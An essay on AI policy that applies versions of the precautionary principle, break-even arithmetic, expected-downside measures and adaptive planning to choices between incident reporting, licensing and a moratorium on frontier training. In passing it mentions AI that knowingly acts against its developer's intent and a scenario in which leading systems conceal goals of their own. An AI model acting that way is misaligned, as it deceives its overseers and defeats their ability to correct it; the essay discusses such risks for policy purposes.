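The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition in a way that helps supporters of a moratorium. On his reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Someone who thinks this about human extinction can value medical progress highly and still accept worst-case reasoning. But the moratorium would then have to prevent extinction, or at least make the worst case less bad. If training continued in secret elsewhere, the country would give up the benefits and face the same worst case.

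Licensing meets the second condition more easily because it lets most useful work continue, but it improves the worst case only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous project. Incident reporting sacrifices hardly anything, but Gardiner's rule gives little support for relying on it alone. The first serious incident could be the catastrophe, so reporting by itself doesn't guarantee an acceptable worst case.

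*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle captures people's intuitions about when to be careful. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation together capture those intuitions better, and that it makes little sense to rank forms of precaution from weak to strong. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and keep further from the rocks, and none of these is a stronger form of another. The AI measures differ similarly. Reporting provides information, licensing makes companies produce evidence before they act, and a moratorium gains time. A government might want all three at different moments, so calling one of them the "moderate" option does little to show whether it suits the danger.

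### Testing the remedy by the same standard

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, answers Sunstein by judging each precaution by the same rule used to justify it. In his proposal, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a government starts from the rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. It then chooses a safety target, a standard of evidence and a precaution, and adjusts them until they meet two demands. Under *consistency*, the rule that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under *efficiency*, the government must choose the least costly precaution that meets the first demand.

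A precautionary rule that accepts thin evidence can both recommend and forbid the same policy. Suppose the rule prohibits anything that could, by a plausible mechanism, lead to an event that kills a million people. It would prohibit frontier training, because an AI system could plausibly help someone build a biological weapon. But it may also prohibit a moratorium on that training, because a moratorium could plausibly stop researchers from finding a vaccine in time for a natural pandemic.

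Steel proposes raising the standard of evidence only as far as needed to remove the contradiction. For instance, the government might count a danger only if tests on existing AI systems support it. The case about weapons could rest on the 2025 tests in which developers couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. Opponents of the moratorium would need similar evidence that AI can greatly speed up work on vaccines. If they had it, the contradiction would remain, and the government would have to raise the standard again or find a different precaution.

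Even if a moratorium passes the consistency test, it is justified only if it is the cheapest way to meet the target. If licensing would prevent the same disasters at lower cost, the moratorium fails the efficiency test. Its supporters therefore have to show that licensing would not prevent them, perhaps because no regulator could tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. Incident reporting easily passes the consistency test and costs least, but it can meet the target only if smaller incidents give warning before the disaster. It is more useful here as a source of the evidence that Steel's other steps require.

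Lobbyists could exploit this procedure because, when the standard of evidence is low, anyone can block a precaution by describing a plausible way the precaution itself could cause a disaster. Steel's starting rule that uncertainty must not lead to endless delay limits this tactic, but it sets no deadline.

Steel also draws on history to argue that delay is more worrying than excess. He examined cases that critics call excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, and that the rules they did adopt were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label for products containing saccharin. Late action on real dangers, by contrast, often led to serious and lasting harm. These cases support incident reporting better than they support a moratorium. If mistaken precautions did little damage because they were mild and reversible, they don't show that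 a mistaken ban on frontier training would be harmless.

### A separate rule for ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) keep the reversed burden of proof but limit it to actions that risk ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They argue that nobody should take such an action until its proponents have shown with near-certainty that it is safe. For local harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

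The argument from repetition is that small risks accumulate when people keep accepting them. If each exposure carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. One exposure to a risk of 1 in 10,000 may seem reasonable, but after 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is 63 percent. If every new generation of AI models carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, the risk over twenty generations would be 18 percent.

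The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same with each generation. If better safety methods halved it each time, the total would never exceed 2 percent. If more capable models were more dangerous, the total could rise much faster than calculated. The argument is strong against accepting the same risk indefinitely, but it doesn't show that a single training run is unacceptable.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever. Any nonzero probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Differences in probability, however large, then become irrelevant. Suppose frontier training carries a 1 percent chance of extinction and a moratorium carries a 0.1 percent chance, because the world would have weaker defences against an engineered pathogen. Both expected losses are infinite, so comparing them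 gives no reason to prefer the moratorium, even though its risk of extinction is ten times lower.

Sunstein's objection therefore applies again whenever both choices carry some risk of ruin. The natural fix is to choose the one with the smaller risk, but then the government has to estimate the probabilities, and much of the rule's appeal was that it didn't require such estimates.

A government also has to decide which activities could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues say that analysts can do this by studying how harm would spread, without estimating how likely it is. They include genetically modified crops and want severe limits on them, but they consider the harm from nuclear power more limited and better understood. Sunstein argues that banning the same crops could also kill people, since modified rice might improve diets in poor countries. Experts will probably disagree about frontier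 AI too. A system that can copy itself across the internet could plausibly cause ruin, unlike a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

### Where the versions part over AI

| Version | Incident reporting | Licensing of frontier training | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Supports it as a cheap measure | Supports it if it is cost-effective | Gives little support while its cost-effectiveness is in dispute |
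| Sachs's strong version | Compatible, but leaves companies free to act first | Supports it most directly | Supports it only if no company can justify going ahead |
| Gardiner | Too weak on its own | Supports it if regulators can recognise danger | Supports it if the lost benefits matter little beside the harm, and the ban works |
| Steel | Supports it as a source of evidence | Supports it if it meets the safety target at the lowest cost | Supports it only if nothing cheaper meets the target |
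| Taleb and colleagues | Too late for ruin, useful for local harm | Supports it only with near-certain proof of safety | Supports it if training could bring ruin |

A government that wants incident reporting hardly needs to choose between these versions of the precautionary principle, because none of them gives a reason to reject it. The choice matters for licensing, because the Rio version requires supporters of licensing to show that it is cost-effective, while Sachs's strong version requires the company to show why it should be free to train its model. When nobody has good evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses, so the choice of version can decide whether the government adopts licensing.

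The clearest conflict over a moratorium on frontier AI training is between Steel's version of the precautionary principle and that of Taleb and colleagues. Steel would compare the moratorium with less burdensome precautions and ask whether it creates dangers as serious as those it prevents. Taleb and colleagues would not let any benefit outweigh a real chance of ruin. A minister who accepts their rule and believes that frontier training could cause extinction has to stop it, even if she thinks the chance is tiny. Under Gardiner's version, she would first ask how much the country would miss what it gave up.

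Licensing can also amount to a moratorium, depending on what counts as proof of safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, describes several kinds of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The simplest is that tests show the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues considered this suitable for the models of the time but warned that it might soon stop working. The most demanding is that researchers understand the model well enough to certify that it will produce only safe outputs, which they were far from being able to do.

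A regulator that accepted evidence of incapacity could license weaker models, but one that insisted on full understanding would have to refuse every application, turning the licensing law into a moratorium. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a company applying for a *training* licence would have to predict what the model will be able to do, or the regulator would have to grant permission in stages as training went on.

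### Which risks can wait?

For most risks, Shah and colleagues prefer "observe and mitigate" to precaution. Under this approach, a company releases a technology in stages, watches for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and then adds safeguards that fit the problems it finds. Shah and colleagues argue that early rules can backfire, and cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought economic benefits without making flying less safe.

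Shah and colleagues make an exception for severe harm, meaning harm large enough to damage humanity significantly, because a company can't wait for the first case before acting. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation before the first test. But Shah and colleagues also defer addressing some severe risks, because they don't expect the necessary capabilities soon and defences are easier to design once researchers know how a capability arises.

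| Approach | Risks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and mitigate | Harms that already occur regularly, such as fatal car crashes | Experience shows which safeguards work |
| Precaution now | Deliberate misuse, and AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | The harm could be severe and the capabilities are foreseeable |
| Defer | Goals that change as a system learns in use, AI that edits its own weights, new dangers from superintelligence | The capabilities are not yet in sight |
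| Outside the plan | AI mistakes, and harms from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems | Standard engineering can reduce mistakes, and the other harms need new norms or institutions |

"Precaution" in this plan means research, testing and safeguards inside a company, so it doesn't amount to support for licensing or a moratorium. The plan leaves society to decide how bad a harm must be to count as severe. But the company decides which severe risks are foreseeable enough to work on, and a company racing against rivals has an incentive to delay work on risks that are expensive to address.

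One deferred risk is that a system's goals might drift as it learns new concepts in use, which could undo the effects of its safety training. Shah and colleagues thought this unlikely in the near term, partly because AI systems were poor at learning new skills from little experience. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, and recommended watching for improvement. But AI had already improved quickly on these puzzles, with OpenAI's o3 making a breakthrough in December 2024. These gains weaken one reason for deferring the problem, though they don't show that goals will drift.

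The plan assumes that researchers will see deferred risks coming because AI capabilities do not usually jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. Even if capabilities never jump, the warning time depends on how fast those inputs grow. Suppose researchers can recognise a danger two doublings of inputs before it arrives, and need ten months to build a defence. If inputs double every six months, they have a year and finish in time. If AI speeds up its own development and inputs double every two months, they have only four months and do not finish in time.

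Shah and colleagues recognise the problem and say that safety research must speed up too. In the near term, they expect AI to help safety research about as much as capability research, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. They find the longer term hard to predict. But some defences also depend on people passing laws, training inspectors or replacing vulnerable equipment, and AI may not speed up that work nearly as much.

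A government that copied this sorting would also leave out harms that arise from the interaction of many organisations, such as a gradual loss of human control that no individual company causes. Shah and colleagues exclude these harms because a single developer can do little about them, not because they are remote. Creating the norms and institutions to prevent them is mostly a job for governments, so governments need to decide for themselves which of these risks can wait.

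## Should policy minimise the expected downside?

A common answer is that governments should delay preparing for very few risks. A government that prepares for a danger that never comes wastes some money, while a danger that catches it unprepared could do far more harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about what might follow if AI sped up its own development, compares this to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. It adds that much of the preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary.

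This is the asymmetry argument, and it rests on four premises:

1. Being unprepared for rapid AI progress would cost far more than preparing for it needlessly.
2. Rapid progress is not negligibly likely.
3. Preparation would greatly reduce the loss if progress is rapid.
4. Preparation does no comparable harm of its own.

A homeowner can more or less assume that insurance will pay out, because the insurer has promised to in writing, and that it will do no harm beyond its cost. A government has no such assurance that its preparations for AI will work or that they will do no damage.

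*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, provides some evidence on the second and third premises. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to have catastrophic results by 2030, first under business as usual and then if governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. For misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, the estimate fell from about 17 percent to 9 percent. For weapons and cyberattacks, it fell from about 21 percent to 12 percent. None of the 24 estimates fell below 5 percent.

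These are opinions, and part of the fall may only reflect that a high estimate has more room to drop. The experts also had to assume that the efforts were cost-effective, so their answers can't support the fourth premise.

Sarma and colleagues support the argument by pointing out that preparation is useful even if it turns out to be premature. If transformative AI arrived only in 2050, a government that had started in the 2020s would have paid early for technical staff, testing facilities and monitoring, but it could use them in the meantime. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvised. But Sarma and colleagues also point out that many of these preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines, which is a reason to doubt the third premise.

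### How likely does rapid progress have to be?

The second premise is vague until someone works out how likely is likely enough. The invented losses for Wait, Prepare and Restrict give an answer. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out continued progress, and let p be the probability of rapid progress and 1 − p the probability of slow progress. The expected losses are:

- **Wait:** 100p
- **Prepare:** 5(1 − p) + 45p = 5 + 40p
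- **Restrict:** 30(1 − p) + 20p = 30 − 10p

Wait and Prepare tie when 100p = 5 + 40p, so p = 1/12, or about 8 percent. Prepare and Restrict tie when 5 + 40p = 30 − 10p, so p = 1/2. Wait is therefore best if the probability of rapid progress is below 1/12, Prepare is best between 1/12 and 1/2, and Restrict is best above 1/2.

These break-even points follow a general formula. If a more cautious policy adds C points of loss when progress is slow and prevents B points when it is rapid, it has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than C / (C + B). Moving from Wait to Prepare adds 5 points and prevents 55, so the break-even point is 5/60. Moving from Prepare to Restrict adds 25 and prevents 25, so the break-even point is 25/50.

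Two advisers who put the chance of rapid progress at 10 percent and 45 percent respectively should therefore both recommend Prepare. Only an adviser who is quite sure that progress will be slow should recommend Wait.

The argument supports Restrict much less easily, because the asymmetry disappears after the step from Wait to Prepare. Choosing Wait over Prepare risks 55 avoidable points to save 5, but choosing Prepare over Restrict risks 25 to save 25. Supporters of a moratorium can hide this by comparing Restrict only with Wait. Restrict is 30 points worse than Wait if progress is not rapid and 80 points better if it is, so it looks worthwhile once the probability of rapid progress exceeds about 27 percent. At that probability, however, Prepare is better than either.

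The doubt about timing also raises the break-even point. Suppose preparations have only an even chance of being ready in time, and late ones save nothing but still lose 5 points. Prepare then saves an average of 25 points under rapid progress instead of 55, and the break-even point doubles to 1 in 6.

### Costs that are hard to count

Sarma and colleagues see most of the trouble in the fourth premise. Money and staff that go to speculative dangers are not available for present ones. Rules written too early or badly can burden start-ups more than the large companies that can afford lawyers. They can obstruct people who publish open models, which leaves power with a few laboratories. They can also stop defenders from using today's AI tools. They may discourage research too, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. These harms are spread over many people and years, so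 they attract less attention than a disaster would.

If these hidden costs add h points to Prepare's loss in both futures in the example, the break-even point against Wait becomes (5 + h)/60. It rises from 8 percent to 25 percent if h is 10, and to 50 percent if h is 25. A supporter and an opponent of Prepare could agree about the chance of rapid progress and still disagree about the policy, because neither can measure h.

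A government can limit the problem by choosing measures that leave less room for hidden costs. A public laboratory that tests AI models costs money, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing research. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, recommends a similar strategy called radical optionality. Governments would quickly build institutions, sources of information and legal powers for a wide range of futures, but avoid overregulating in the short term. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, and neither try to win the race to AGI nor slow it down.

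Sarma and colleagues also object that the asymmetry can justify almost any amount of spending, since someone can defend each new safety programme by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The remedy is to apply the break-even test to every additional step, because the first package's excellent ratio doesn't justify later ones. Suppose a second package of preparations makes the outcome another 5 points worse if progress is slow but only 10 points better if it is rapid. It is worth having only if the probability of rapid progress is above 1 in 3. For a third package that makes the outcome 5 points worse or 2 points better, the probability must be above about 71 percent.

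Preparation can be expensive. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by a group of investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff, imagines Europe falling so far behind in AI that it becomes poor and powerless. It calls for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. According to the newsletter writer Frederike, that would mean going from about 2 gigawatts to 55 in five years, and the new data centres would use more electricity than Germany did in 2024. Europe would also depend more heavily on American cloud companies. Frederike objects that the scenario dramatises the harm of ignoring a real danger but leaves out the harm of acting on a false one. Anyone who used the asymmetry argument for this plan would have to show that building tens of gigawatts of the wrong infrastructure would be a minor loss.

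### A break-even point in dollars

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much it would be worth spending on one kind of preparation, reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

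The right amount to spend also depends on how much the money achieves. In Jones's baseline case, AI brings a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for those ten years. The figure falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to zero if it is 0.1 percent.

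Jones's approximate condition for spending anything at all is

ξ × T × W > 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worth it. With an initial risk of 0.1 percent, W is ten times smaller and the product is only 0.3. The break-even risk is about a third of 1 percent by this approximation and about a quarter of 1 percent by Jones's full formula.

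Jones then ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. That share depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that spending is pointless. But the results do show that the second premise is of little use without the third, because a danger can be quite likely and still not worth spending on if nobody knows how to reduce it.

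These amounts are large even though the baseline gives no weight to future generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that society invests far too little in reducing existential risk from AI. But Jones assumes that companies will develop AI, and Growiec and Prettner recommend more safety research. Their results support a generous version of Prepare and leave open whether Restrict is justified.

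### What "expected downside" measures

The asymmetry argument compares expected losses, including missed benefits. A more cautious rule is to minimise the expected downside, which counts only outcomes below some reference level τ. If v(a, s) is the value of policy a in future s and P(s) is the probability of that future, the expected downside is

D(a) = Σₛ P(s) × max(0, τ − v(a, s)).

An outcome ten points below the reference level counts as ten, and every outcome above it counts as zero, however good it is.

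The expected downside comes from finance. Investors often measure risk by variance, which treats a surprisingly large gain as just as risky as an equally large loss. In the 1970s, Bawa and Fishburn studied lower partial moments, which count only shortfalls below a fixed target. *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026) traces this history. The expected downside is the first-order moment, which *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) defines following Fishburn. The second-order moment squares each shortfall before averaging, which gives large losses more weight. A 5 percent chance of falling 40 points short is as bad as a 50 percent chance of falling 4 points short by the first-order measure, but ten times worse by the second-order measure.

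Comparing two policies shows how expected downside differs from three measures that people easily confuse with it. Policy A has a 95 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 percent chance of losing 40. Policy B is certain to gain 10. Conditional value at risk, another measure from finance, is the average result in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
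|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value (expected loss with the sign reversed) | 93 | 10 | A |
| Worst outcome | −40 | 10 | B |
| Average of the worst 5 percent of cases | −40 | 10 | B |
| Average of the worst 10 percent of cases | 30 | 10 | A |
| Expected downside, reference level 0 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Expected downside, reference level 100 | 7 | 90 | A |

With the reference level at 0, a government that minimises expected downside chooses B, which avoids an expected downside of 2 points but gives up 83 points of expected value. With the reference level at 100, it chooses A, because B always falls 90 points short. Whether forgone benefits count depends on the reference level. In this example, the choice switches from B to A when the level passes about 12.6.

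If the reference level is at least as high as the best possible outcome, the expected downside equals the reference level minus the expected value, so minimising it ranks policies the same way as minimising expected loss. Conditional value at risk depends on a similar choice, the share of worst cases to average over. Policy A loses 40 in all of the worst 5 percent of cases but gains 100 in half of the worst 10 percent, so its average is a loss of 40 with the first cutoff and a gain of 30 with the second.

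The same thing happens with the AI losses, where the reference level becomes a loss that the government is prepared to overlook. It counts only the part of each loss above that limit:

| Loss the government overlooks | Prepare is best if the chance of rapid progress is... | Restrict is best if it is... |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | between 8 and 50 percent | above 50 percent |
| 10 points | up to 44 percent | above 44 percent |
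| 20 points | up to 29 percent | above 29 percent |
| 30 points | never | anything above zero |

Restrict loses 30 points under slow progress because it keeps useful products off the market. Ignoring losses of up to 30 points leaves out this entire loss, which makes Restrict the best policy even if rapid progress has only a one-in-a-million chance. A minister who proposes to "minimise the downside" may therefore be choosing a moratorium without realising it.

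For this reason, a government shouldn't choose policies solely by minimising expected downside. It could use the measure as a constraint, and choose the policy with the highest expected value among those whose expected downside is below a limit. With a reference level of 0 and a limit of 3, it would choose A over B. It would still have to defend the reference level and the limit, but it could no longer ignore a benefit of 83 points.

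### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The break-even formula is awkward because the probability needed to justify a policy shrinks towards zero as the possible saving grows. If Prepare cost 5 points and could save 50 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability above one in ten million. People who think AI could end humanity, and with it all future generations, may well use numbers like these.

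Philosophers know the problem as Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. A stranger threatens you with an astronomical punishment unless you hand over some money. You are almost certain he can't carry out the threat. But if he makes the punishment big enough, the expected loss from refusing exceeds the money he wants, so you pay. Minimising the expected downside leads to the same result, because it also multiplies losses by their probabilities.

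A simple defence is to ignore any danger below a minimum probability, as the UK's National Security Risk Assessment does with its cut-off of once in 100,000 years. But whether a danger is ignored then depends on how officials describe it. If they divide a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year into three equally likely versions, each has a probability of 1 in 150,000 and all three are ignored. The cut-off may also fail to exclude the dangers its defenders have in mind. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts put the risks of advanced AI well above it.

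*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) gives a less arbitrary answer based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success, and a better chance of reaching some level. By itself this rule settles few questions, because a risky option usually has a higher chance of both very good and very bad results. But people are also deeply uncertain about how good the world will be apart from the effects of their choice. Tarsney shows that when this background uncertainty is large enough, many gambles with a higher expected value also become dominant. Gambles whose advantage depends on a sufficiently tiny chance of an extreme result do not, so the rule doesn't require anyone to accept them.

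This argument explains why a person might insure against a 5 percent risk and still refuse to pay the mugger. It doesn't give governments a single cut-off, because the right cut-off depends on how much background uncertainty there is. It also applies most naturally to someone who judges choices partly by the total value of the resulting world, and few finance ministries judge choices that way.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, offer an answer better suited to democratic governments. They object that the argument from future generations would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in the risk of extinction. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on what people would pay for their own safety, already justifies much more spending on catastrophes than governments now do. It also limits that spending, as in Jones's model, where the best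 amount of spending was zero at a risk of 0.1 percent.

Most of the debate about AI does not involve the tiny probabilities of Pascal's mugging. Jones reports that in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but basing policy on a 5 percent risk is no more a case of Pascal's mugging than buying fire insurance is. A supporter of preparation does come close to it if she answers every doubt about the probability by claiming that the catastrophe would be even bigger.

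### When caution has victims too

Much of the case against Restrict concerns harms that restriction could cause. Precautions create new risks, and Sunstein warns in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating the worst case could also rule out large benefits, including what he calls potential "miracles".

The clearest example of a possible miracle is medicine. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than people might be able to cure most diseases and stop ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares developing such a system to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without it. With it, everyone's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance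 that the system kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The limit on acceptable risk is so high mostly because the model assumes a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them 60 years instead, the limit would be 33 percent. The result also depends on averaging over good and bad outcomes. At a risk of 96 percent, the model rates a 4 percent chance of an extremely long life above the near-certainty of an ordinary one. Few people would make that choice for themselves, let alone for everybody else.

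Here too, minimising expected downside gives opposite answers for different reference levels. If the level is 40 more years of life, even a 1 percent risk makes launching worse than never launching, because launching could leave people with less than they already expect. If the level is 1,400 years, never launching leaves everyone 1,360 years short, so launching again has the smaller expected downside at any risk below 97 percent.

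Bostrom's more detailed models allow a delay while researchers make the system safer. Unless the initial risk is very high, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it. He considers only the interests of people alive today and says that his results don't by themselves imply any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

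The case for speed also weakens if there is another way to get some of the benefits. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends a model in which AI brings both fast economic growth and a risk of extinction. When the economy can also grow without advanced AI, there is less reason to accept a high risk. Bostrom likewise accepts that people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence if ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing.

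Delayed medicine is a much stronger objection to Restrict than to Prepare, because testing models and drawing up emergency plans need not hold up drug research. In the two-future example, if lost treatments doubled Restrict's loss under slow progress to 60, Restrict would have a lower expected loss than Prepare only when the probability of rapid progress was above 69 percent. Prepare's advantage over Wait would stay the same.

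A rival's lead also affects Restrict and Prepare differently. If restrictions let a hostile country pull ahead, adding 20 points to Restrict's loss under rapid progress, the break-even point between Prepare and Restrict would rise from 50 to 83 percent. With 25 extra points, Restrict would never be better than Prepare. If Prepare slowed the home country instead, adding the same 20 points to Prepare's loss, its break-even point against Wait would rise only from 8 to 12.5 percent.

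Preparation might not make a country lose its lead. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that the value a country gets from AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A country that adopts AI quickly and then has to shut down its power grid or payment system may fall further behind than one that spends a few extra months on resilience. This is plausible, but it depends on how often serious incidents happen and whether being first gives a country a lasting advantage.

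Both Restrict and Wait could concentrate power. Without rules, a few AI companies could become too strong for governments to control. But Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work into the armed forces, where there is less public oversight, and that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of surveillance and control. He also thinks that a pause that came too early and seemed pointless could make people less willing to accept a later one that they needed. The loss table includes none of these effects. The three that Bostrom describes would count against Restrict, and the growth of companies that governments can't control would count against Wait.

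### Who bears the loss?

A single figure for expected downside can also hide who suffers. A loss of 5 points could mean that everyone loses 5, or that a tenth of the population loses 50 and the rest lose nothing. Investors can reasonably add up their own gains and losses, but a government that does this with a whole population is treating some people's gains as making up for other people's losses.

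With superintelligence, the division partly follows age and health. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, while young and healthy people have time to wait for a safer system. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, in line with many theories of public policy, the best launch date moves earlier. But people may not vote purely out of self-interest, and a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake.

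The choice of reference level also changes how much particular groups appear to lose. If a government measures losses from people's present condition, a patient who dies because a cure arrives ten years late counts as losing nothing, since she was already dying. If it measures from the best possible future, a healthy person whose life stays the same appears to have suffered an enormous loss.

Regulation and accidents also harm some groups more than others. A start-up may close because it can't afford to comply with a rule that barely affects its largest competitor. If there is no rule, a company's owners keep most of the profit from moving fast, while people who never bought its products share the danger. Jones calls these effects on others huge and thinks the market will almost certainly handle them badly without intervention. A government that publishes an estimate of expected downside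 should therefore break it down by group, at least for patients, workers, small companies and the wider public.

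## Can action be tied to triggers set in advance?

A government can move between Wait, Prepare and Restrict as evidence comes in. It can begin with measures that cost little and decide in advance what evidence would make it tighten or relax them. Sarma and colleagues base their advice on this idea, separating policies that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives from those that make sense only on some timelines.

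### Measures for any timeline

Sarma and colleagues consider four measures useful on any timeline: technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. All four build institutions and don't depend on a particular kind of AI, so they should remain useful even if researchers abandon today's methods. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, while a wait-and-see approach to workers who may lose their jobs makes sense only if they are long. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state such assumptions openly and reassess them as evidence comes in.

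It is less clear that the four measures are no-regret, meaning worth their cost even if AI progress is slow. If progress is slow, engineers hired to test frontier models could check the software that assesses welfare claims or reads medical scans, but there would be much less work for a secure laboratory that studies AI-assisted biological weapons.

Some of these measures could also do harm. If government testers miss a dangerous ability and approve a model, the company may release it more widely than it would have without their approval. An international forum can give its members an excuse to postpone their own rules.

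"Low-regret" is therefore more accurate. In the invented example, Prepare loses 5 points under slow progress while Wait loses nothing, so the regret is small but not zero. A government can reasonably accept that, as long as it doesn't use the label to avoid comparing the measure's cost with other uses of the money.

### Which signal for which policy

Policies also differ in the evidence that should set their timing. Sarma and colleagues match them as follows:

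| Policy | What should set its timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrated capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it |
| Support for research, skills and computing | No signal, because support should be continuous | Projects take years, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
| Help for workers | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Officials can measure these effects and adjust the help |

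For security, this means government testers need access to models before release. They also have to assess practical obstacles, such as how hard it is to exploit a weakness in a real network, because these partly determine whether a new ability favours attackers.

A government can wait for a trigger before spending money on support for workers, but it needs to prepare that support in advance. Retraining programmes, benefits that follow people from job to job, and room in the budget for higher unemployment payments all take years to set up. Even these may not be enough if AI quickly automates a large share of office work, because comparable new jobs may not appear.

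The case for continuous support of innovation is weaker than the table suggests. Governments shouldn't start and stop funding whenever a forecast changes, but they may still need to change which research they fund if AI turns out to be dangerous. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, where leading systems conceal goals of their own, public money that made those systems more capable could add to the danger. A government could keep its total funding steady and still specify in advance what evidence would lead it to move money towards safety research.

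Sarma and colleagues say governments should revise plans based on long timelines if, for example, an AI system completes on its own software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They add that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s.

### How the Dutch plan for a rising sea

Dutch planners have worked out in more detail how to tie action to later evidence. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and the national Delta Programme covers its flood defences and fresh water. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the programme uses adaptive policy pathways, in which planners map out several possible sequences of measures, start with one, and move to the next measure as conditions change.

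A measure reaches its *tipping point* when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets its objective. To anticipate this, planners watch *signposts*, such as sea level or river flow, and choose a trigger value for each. They also estimate the *lead time*, the time needed to study, prepare and build the next measure. The latest safe date for a decision is the date of the tipping point minus the lead time.

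The Maeslant barrier, a pair of gates that protect Rotterdam from storm surges, shows why lead time matters. The gates normally stay open for ships and close about once every 15 years. If the sea rose by one metre, they would close about three times a year. If it rose by 1.5 metres, they would close about 30 times a year, blocking part of the port for weeks each storm season.

Suppose the government wants to replace the barrier before it has to close more than once a year. Under the Delta Programme's usual scenarios, the barrier would reach that point around 2075 at the earliest. With strong warming and rapid melting in Antarctica, that could happen around 2060. A replacement takes about 30 years to plan and build, so the government would have to decide by about 2045 in the slower case and 2030 in the faster one.

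The government can't tell from sea level measurements by 2030 which projection is right, because the projections barely differ until about 2050. If it waited until then to find out, it would finish the new barrier around 2080, twenty years too late if the sea follows the faster projection.

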